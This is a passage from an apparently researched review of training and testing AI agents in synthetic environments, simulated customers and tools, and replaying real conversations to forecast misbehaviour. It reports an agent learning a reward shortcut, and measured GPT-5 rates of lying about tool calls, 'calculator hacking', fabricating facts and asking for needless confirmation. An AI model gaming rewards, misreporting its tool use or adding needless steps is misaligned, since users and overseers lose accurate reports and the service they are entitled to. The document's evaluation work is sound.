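| SynthWorlds-RM | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on real data worked better on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which draw on the same 2018 Wikipedia as the real training questions. The paper reports that fictional training transfers better to the three newer sets, and for the Qwen models this is true on average. But one of those sets, SynthWorlds-SM, is also fictional. It repeats the questions of SynthWorlds-RM with real names replaced by invented ones. On SynthWorlds-RM, which uses real facts from 2025, training on real data did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

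This leaves FRAMES as the only set of questions about the real world on which training on fictional data clearly worked better. Its questions take up to fifteen steps to answer. The fictional training questions took up to seven, while those from HotpotQA, a main source of the real training data, take two, so the longer chains of steps may explain some of the advantage. The other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, did better with real training data on the newer sets as well.

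An agent that scores higher on the SynthWorlds set with real names than on the one with invented names is probably relying partly on memorized facts. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this advantage was 8 points before training and 11 after training on real data. It disappeared after training on fictional data, which suggests that the model had learned to look things up. The same training did not remove Phi-4-mini's advantage, which rose from 7.0 points to 8.4.

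The tests use real facts and wording, but the agents searched a fixed collection of documents supplied with each test set instead of the live web. Pooling the documents from all six sets made the collection larger and messier, but lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter model's average score only slightly, from 48.4 to 46.5.

A training world can reward the wrong skill. In one variation, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as a person's occupation or date of birth. These details were so distinctive that an agent could often find the right article with one search, by pasting in the entire question. It could then earn the reward without breaking the question into steps.

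Agents trained in this world kept the habit on real questions, and their skill carried over less well than that of agents trained in the simpler world. One question was which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of *Valotte*. An agent trained in this world searched for the whole question six times in slightly different words, then named one of the performer's own songs. An agent trained in the simpler world first found out that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, and answered "Hey Jude".

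Agents trained in the simpler world scored as well in a newly invented population of 1,000 people as in the original population, which showed that they had not memorised facts about the original. This test might not reveal the shortcut, however, because the new population also has distinctive details.

### Tools acted out by a language model

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, which trains agents without a working environment. In one version, GPT-5 and o4-mini generate complete conversations from examples, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. This turned about 5,000 examples of airline and retail customer service into 90,000 training conversations. In the other version, the agent learns by reinforcement, while o4-mini generates the tools' replies and grades each attempt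 as a success or failure.

The training worked well on τ²-bench, a revised version of *τ-bench*, even though language models tested in *EnvSimBench* usually failed to predict how a tool call changes stored data. Qwen3-8B's average airline and retail score rose from 23.8% to 49.3% after training on the conversations, and to 51.0% after reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 36.9% to 58.9%, ahead of the 54.2% of OpenAI's much older GPT-4o. Perhaps an unreliable simulator can still teach general habits, such as how to format a tool call or when to ask for a missing detail. The smallest models started so low that such habits could account for much of their gain.

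Simulated conversations are also cheap to produce in bulk. Li and colleagues compared equal-sized samples and found that simulated conversations were about as useful as those recorded in coded environments for two benchmarks, and more useful for τ²-bench. But more data did not always improve results much. On AgentBench, which covers operating-system commands, shopping and web tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 32.8% before this training, 40.6% after training on 668 recorded examples, and 42.6% after training on 15,000 simulated ones.

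The most surprising result comes from OfficeBench, a set of office tasks that involve several applications. There the researchers could compare reinforcement learning in the simulated environment with reinforcement learning in the benchmark's own:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two-app tasks | Three-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in OfficeBench's own environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
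| Then reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to better error messages. When an action fails, OfficeBench's software returns a short, fixed notice, whereas the simulator, o4-mini, might return a message saying that a meeting overlaps with a lunch break. The agent could then correct its mistake, complete the task and earn a reward to learn from. The agent's better score on OfficeBench suggests that it had not come to depend on those explanations. A simulator can thus train an agent better because it is less realistic, although the same helpful messages would make a test too easy.

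OfficeBench is a coded benchmark, although the paper calls its software the real environment. In τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 plays the customers. Simia's results therefore show that skill carries over from one simulation to another, so the agents learned more than the quirks of their own simulator. The results do not show how the agents would serve real customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators may differ from real deployments in ways that bias the training.

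### Generated websites with impossible tasks

Simulated scores can also be too low. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* examined 500 websites generated by a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects on each. Typical defects were a checkout link that leads nowhere and a product that costs $49 on one page and $59 on another. Only 48.6% of the tasks on these sites could be completed, so even a perfect agent would have failed more than half of them. Such failures also harm training, because an agent can do everything right and still get no reward.

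The paper's remedy is to check and repair each site before training. Ordinary programs look for broken links and invalid data. Four checkers based on GPT-4 then look for missing page elements, implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks with no possible solution. The system repairs the most serious defects first and checks the affected parts again. Afterwards, 94.8% of the tasks could be completed. The repairs were designed to raise this measure, so a test with people is more convincing. Their success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. When the researchers used only the ordinary programs, people's success rate fell to 27.2%.

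A very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on the repaired sites and completed 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it had not seen. Without the check for impossible tasks, it completed 38.5%. The quality of the synthetic world affected performance, at least in other synthetic worlds.

The paper also reports improved transfer to three benchmarks built by other researchers, WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++. All three are simulated. WebArena consists of self-hosted copies of websites, WebShop is an artificial shop, and MiniWoB++ is a collection of small practice pages. Success on them is evidence that the agent did not just learn the peculiarities of one website generator, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a live site.

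### From a synthetic score to a real one

The makers of the refund agent cannot reliably correct their 92% by subtracting a typical gap. The two gaps for the best agent in *GUI-GENESIS* would put the real success rate at about 85% or about 62%, depending on the grader, and there is no reason to expect either gap to apply to an online shop. The real rate could also be higher than 92%, since some of the 40 failures may come from invented cases with no correct solution.

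The experiments indicate that synthetic training often works, sometimes as well as training on real data, but that its effect on real tasks can't be judged from scores on the synthetic ones. To measure that effect, the shop would need to test the agent on real cases and run the same test on the model from before its synthetic training.

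## Can simulated users and tools replace real ones in a test?

Recruiting real customers for a test is slow and expensive, so many developers use simulated ones.

### How a simulated test works

*τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays a customer, following short instructions that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

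The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to refuse half of the request. It looks up the items and finds that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program checks that the database shows the return of the water bottle and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent earns 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

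This grading works only if each brief leads to a single correct outcome. During the benchmark's development, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempted every retail task more than 40 times, and ambiguous briefs among the tasks it rarely solved were rewritten. The tools are ordinary code, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. Only the wording of the conversation varies between runs, and testers can repeat a task to see how consistent the agent is.

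### The same agent with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in a test of an agent based on GPT-5.2. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, with the same agent and grading program.

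The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, with success rates of up to 77.8%. Chance could move the human figure by about 4 points either way, so it doesn't explain a 14-point difference. But 77.8% is the highest rate among 31 simulators, and a typical one would mislead a tester less. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate users or people, which the researchers attribute to the models' failure to follow their briefs.

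The simulated customers also wrote differently. The examples below come from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and UserLM-8B, one of the four specialised ones:

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
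| Very certain wording | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier and doesn't know the order number. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, when the conversation turned to the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested something else the agent could do.

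Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode" because they supply information early and cooperate when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary each behaviour separately to measure its effect on success.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores, each out of 100:

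USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D₁ to D₄ measure how closely simulated customers match human ones in their style, the information they give, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each averages the scores for several features like those in the table above. If people show a feature at rate H and the simulator at rate M, the score for that feature is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

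ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rates. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the difference between the simulated and human success rates in each band, and averaged the differences according to the number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. These are some of the results, with the calibration error in percentage points:

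| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
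| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 on the index because the researchers compared three groups of participants with one another, and the groups differed. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better: Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. General ability went reliably with a higher index only among OpenAI's GPT models.

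A tester who looks only at the overall index can miss the score they need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes very little like a person, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to the rates with human users as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. GPT-5.1 reacts to errors much more like a person but has twice Claude's calibration error. The calibration error matters most to a shop that wants to predict its agent's success rate, while the behaviour scores are more relevant to finding out how the agent copes with terse or annoyed customers.

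Telling the simulated user to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A better prompt might work, but a developer can't assume that instructions to act more human will make the test more accurate.

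### When the program and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Of the 180 conversations that the program failed, they judged 70.6% successful. Of the 315 that it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore disagreed with the program in almost half of the 495 conversations.

The program may be right in some of these cases. A customer who receives a refund after the shop's 30-day limit will probably call the conversation a success, although the agent broke the policy. The survey also had a separate answer for conversations in which the agent could not help because of a policy and explained this clearly. The program passed 81% of those, which was correct if the agent was right to refuse. Customers can judge whether they got what they wanted, but staff who know the policy have to check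 that the agent applied it correctly.

Participants also gave similar ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance whether the program had passed or failed the agent, so its verdict was almost no guide to the quality of the service. Simulated customers are a poor substitute for people in giving these ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

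### What paid role-players can't show

Unlike a real customer, a participant has to learn the problem from a brief, and if he overlooks half of the request, the program fails the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and examined by hand 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Real customers make mistakes too, but they don't misread a brief, so the 63.6% may be too low for them. It could also be too high, because real customers have problems that no brief describes and may be angrier than paid participants.

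Filtering may have made people's conversations look tidier than they are. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant had carelessly played the role or answered the survey. When checked on 51 conversations labelled by one of the researchers, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject messier conversations, the true difference between people and simulators is larger than reported.

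People also tested only one agent. The researchers retested five simulators with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators came out in roughly the same order, but no people took part in that test. Nearly nine in ten participants had English as their main language. Other researchers have found faulty tasks and grading rules in *τ-bench*. These faults affect the exact success rates, but they were the same for people and simulators.

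### Which customers the simulator represents worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 40 people for most of their groups, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The researchers removed cues about identity and personality from the briefs, so the simulator played one generic customer, and they compared every group with it:

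| Group | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
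| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator imitated speakers of African American Vernacular English least accurately. Among the younger groups, it was just as inaccurate for Indian participants. The difference in success between the two American dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, but one of the two dialect groups at that age had only 22 people. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

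An average can hide such errors. The test used 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, only about 5 points above the 45.2% for all the American participants. The averages are this close because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the calibration error is 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved with the simulator, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

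Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Each task's level depended on just five simulated attempts, and an agent that failed all five may have been partly unlucky. A second round of simulated attempts would probably also have produced less extreme rates. This affects every group's error, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between the dialects.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If the shop made the same switch between two tests, its refund agent could appear to improve by about 9 points even though it hadn't changed.

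### Comparing simulated tools with real ones

Simulated tools are easier to check than simulated customers, because a tester can send the same call to the real tool and the simulated one and compare the replies. The comparison is fair only if both start from the same data. Otherwise a simulated shop might reject a refund because the order isn't in its database.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of apps such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace app Lark. They sent requests to the real tools from test accounts, some of them deliberately faulty, and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote code that reproduced this behaviour. To test the Lark simulator, they took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half not. For each one, they reconstructed the data as it was just before the call, loaded it into the simulator and repeated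 the call.

The simulator agreed with the real tools about whether the call should succeed in 47 of 50 cases (94%). A simulator based only on the tools' documentation agreed in 29 (58%). It rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had worked, often because it applied rules that didn't exist, and accepted 8 that had failed. The recorded failures were useful because documentation seldom describes every hidden rule and error message.

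With 50 calls, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%. The test also checks one call at a time. If each call had an independent 6% chance of a wrong verdict, only 54% of ten-call attempts would have no wrong verdicts. A matching reply also doesn't prove that the simulator stored the right data, as the tests in *EnvSimBench* showed. The refund agent's developers should therefore compare the order record as well as the reply, include a refund that times out after the money has moved, and use calls that weren't used to build the simulator. Tests that replay recorded conversations need the same check whenever a simulated tool answers a new call.

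### Comparing synthetic test cases with real ones

A tester can also check the cases themselves. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) compares a synthetic set of cases with a real one on validity, fidelity and diversity. Validity is the share of cases in which the reference answer fulfils the request. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic cases resemble the real ones, and diversity is how much the synthetic cases differ from one another. An earlier version, *ESDAE*, examined only fidelity and diversity.

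Many fidelity measures compare distributions. Suppose 60% of tool calls in the shop's real records are order lookups, 30% are refunds and 10% are escalations, but in the synthetic cases the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The differences are 10, 15 and 5 points, and half their sum, 15 points, is the total variation distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 100 for distributions with nothing in common. Other measures compare the order of tool calls and the meaning of the messages.

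*SynAE* also runs several agents on both sets. The task difficulty difference is the average gap between an agent's success rates on the two sets, and a rank correlation measures whether the agents rank in the same order on both. The two measures can give different results. As the researchers replaced more words in the original requests, the pattern of tool use became less like the real one, but the order of the agents hardly changed. They used only three agents, with roughly 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the order was easy to preserve.

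One case study shows why a single measure is not enough. The researchers took a set of requests for tourist attractions and removed most of those about culture, sport, food and guides, which lowered the set's diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. They first tried to restore the missing kinds by swapping keywords in the remaining requests. This raised diversity to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request about sport might now be followed by a question about museums. Generating new requests with GPT-4o-mini raised diversity to 0.70, with validity at 0.99 and fidelity at 0.94.

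The "real" data in these experiments came from existing benchmarks rather than from a company's customers. The method compares finished records, so it can't check how a simulated customer reacts during a conversation. Its measure of fidelity also depends on how well the real sample covers what customers do. If the shop has collected 200 real conversations and none involves an expired gift card, a synthetic set that leaves out that case will still look faithful.

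### Ranking agents and predicting their scores

A developer may want a simulator to show which of two agents is better, or to show how often one will succeed. Robotics researchers have measured both, because they can run the same control system in a simulator and on a physical robot. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, compared five systems on a cheap robot arm that moves household objects. None had trained on real data from that setup. Each attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulator and on a real table:

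| System | Simulated success | Real success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π₀.₅ | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulator ranked all five models in the right order, a rank correlation of 1. Its success rates were much less reliable. GR00T N1.7 was 11 points behind Galaxea 0.5 in simulation but 29 points behind on the real arm. One cause was that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, and the robots kept knocking it. The order of the last three models is also uncertain because their real results were close, with 11, 8 and 7 successes in 45 attempts.

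In *DREAM* (2026), the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones, although the comparison between systems still held. Hickok's suggestion to read a simulated rate as an upper bound on the real one therefore can't be a general rule. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real scores across seven tasks. A high correlation means the scores rise together along a straight line, which can happen even if every simulated score is 20 points too high.

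Simulators can also rank systems incorrectly. In 2024, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER and reported that its results correlated strongly with real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with 1,115 new attempts on a real robot. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER and 0.58 and 0.70 for the other two. One simulator matched the real ranking of the five systems exactly when the researchers varied the wording of the instructions, but its ranking did not correlate with the real one when they varied lighting and image quality. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each system had only five real attempts per task and type of variation.

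Simulated customers are largely untested even as a way to rank agents. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each had people interact with only one agent, so neither experiment can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Even with a correct ranking, the shop would not know whether the better of two refund agents is ready.

### What a simulator must pass before its scores count

The shop should first check what it can without involving new people. Given the same starting data, the simulated tools should return the same replies and make the same changes as the real ones, including when calls fail. Staff should confirm that each test case has a correct answer under the policy, and compare the mix of cases with whatever real records exist. Several models should play the customers, preferably not including the one used for this in training, because the agent may have learned to suit that model's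 habits. If the results vary widely between models, the shop should report the range.

The last check is a matched test, in which people and simulated customers attempt the same cases with the same agent and grading. It can be much smaller than the simulated test. Zhou and colleagues recommend covering each domain with easier and harder tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. They also advise keeping these conversations separate from any that developers used to improve the simulator. The participants should include the kinds of customer the shop serves, because a simulator can match one group well and another poorly.

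Suppose the shop picks 100 of its 500 invented cases and the results are as follows:

| | Succeeds with a person | Fails with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the simulator | 77 | 15 |
| Fails with the simulator | 3 | 5 |

The agent succeeds in 92% of the simulated conversations and 80% of the human ones. Because the cases match, staff can read the 18 in which the outcomes differ to look for the reason. If most of the 15 cases that failed only with human participants follow short or incomplete answers, the simulated test missed a weakness in the agent. If the participants forgot part of their brief, the 80% is too low. A few differences will be due to chance, since the agent can behave differently when it repeats a case. Statistical methods can then combine the results of the small human test and the large simulated one.

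The shop should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept. It shouldn't demand perfect agreement, because groups of people also differ from one another. If the agent changes substantially, the shop needs to run a new matched test, because the gap may no longer be 12 points.

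## Can records of real use be replayed to test a new agent?

A shop that has handled refunds for years has thousands of recorded conversations with real customers. In a replay test, the shop gives a new agent the start of one of these conversations and checks what it does next. Suppose a customer wrote that her kettle had arrived cracked, an employee asked for the order number, and she sent it. The shop removes everything after that message and lets the refund agent take the next step, so the agent is tested on a real customer's problem, wording and typing errors.

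OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

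1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
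5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If X is the new model and Y the old one, r(X→Y) is the rate at which X misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with Y. The method uses r(X→Y) to estimate r(X), the rate at which X misbehaves after release.

The random sample is the main difference from OpenAI's usual safety tests, many of which use prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them. Such prompts show how a model handles difficult cases, but a model that fails on 10% of them might fail on only one ordinary message in 10,000. Williams and colleagues used another language model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

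### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared how well their method, deployment simulation, and OpenAI's difficult selected prompts predicted whether rates of forbidden content would rise or fall. The comparison covered nine kinds of content over three changes of model, or 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Across all 27 changes, deployment simulation was right for 20 and the difficult prompts for 16.

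OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error in the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5. A behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of 15 or about 7. The errors varied widely, however. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
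|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. For the last three behaviours in the table, the developers would have done better to assume that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

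That assumption was hard to beat overall. To compare the forecasts, the researchers used a score that measures how improbable each one made the actual count:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of replies graded after release, K is the number that showed the behaviour, and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. Deployment simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (a test of whether it was better gave a p-value of 0.66). Its much better score on lying about tools was roughly cancelled by its much worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap.

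Williams and colleagues report that their method won on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes, which the no-change assumption can never predict. But developers learn which rates changed only after release. Before then, a forecast of a large change could be correct or could result from an error in the simulation.

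The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, and these forecasts did not significantly beat the no-change assumption or the difficult prompts. The results above come from a second set, registered after the researchers had improved the simulation and GPT-5.4 had been released, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These forecasts beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this as confirmation.

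The search for new misbehaviour has succeeded once, with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour. Calculator hacking was fairly common by the standards of these tests, so this result is little evidence that the method can find rarer problems. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

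### Why the forecasts missed

A replay can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. In their notation:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The first bracket compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate with its real rate on the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment. The second bracket compares its rates on old and new conversations in the same simulated environment, so any difference comes from the sample. If an inaccurate environment halves a rate and older conversations raise it by 20%, the two errors partly cancel and the forecast will be 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the true rate.

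The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. Using only the most recent conversations could probably reduce the smaller error from the sample too, since rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

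A developer can check the replay environment before releasing a new agent by running the current agent on replays of its own recorded conversations. If the shop had an older refund agent that paid out without consent in 2% of real cases, that agent should do the same in about 2% of replayed cases. If it does so in only 0.5%, the shop should repair the replay before using it to judge the new agent.

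### Replaying an agent's tool calls

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, which the record contains, but an agent's next step also depends on the state of other systems. If the shop replays the March conversation in June with its live order system, the lookup will show that the customer got her money back in March and that the 30-day limit has passed. The agent would be right to refuse, but a grader who expected a refund would mark it wrong. An agent with access to the live refund tool might also pay her a second time.

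Williams and colleagues faced this problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose sessions can include hundreds of tool calls. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, took over in the final turn, while a copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. This tool simulator had four aids:

- the rest of the original session, so that it could give the same reply to the same call, including an error message;
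- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a searchable database of calls and replies from other sessions;
- access to network services that allowed it to read data but not change it.

The researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

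This is a large improvement, but the same model simulated the tools and judged the results, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions was a more direct check, and it gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from simulated Codex use.

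The refund agent needs a simpler version. For each recorded conversation, the shop would restore a copy of the order database to its state at that moment, set the clock to the same date, and run the agent's calls on the copy. The shop would need a record of every change to an order, because a nightly backup would miss a refund issued an hour before the conversation.

Even then, the replay would not test the real payment system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the same limit at the digital bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulation before trying them on customers. The agents call tools that have the same format as the real ones, but any tool that would change something returns an invented reply. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. The simulation does not test delays, stored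 changes or side effects in the bank's own systems.

### When the conversation leaves the record

Customers' replies are also hard to replay. Suppose the member of staff in the March conversation asked which of two kettles had cracked, and the customer answered "the blue one". If the refund agent asks for a photo instead, the recorded answer no longer fits, and nobody knows what the customer would have sent.

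Deployment simulation avoids this by stopping after one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were counting bad replies, while the shop wants to know whether the case ends with the right refund. A user simulator could continue the conversation, but it would bring back the errors described in the previous section.

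The shop could also cut each conversation at several points and have staff judge the agent's next step at each one. The later steps would make the agent look better than it is, because by then a competent person has already found the right order and asked the right questions. In real use, the agent would have to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Staff should judge each step on its merits rather than only compare it with the record, because the original employee may have been wrong or there may have been more than one good reply.

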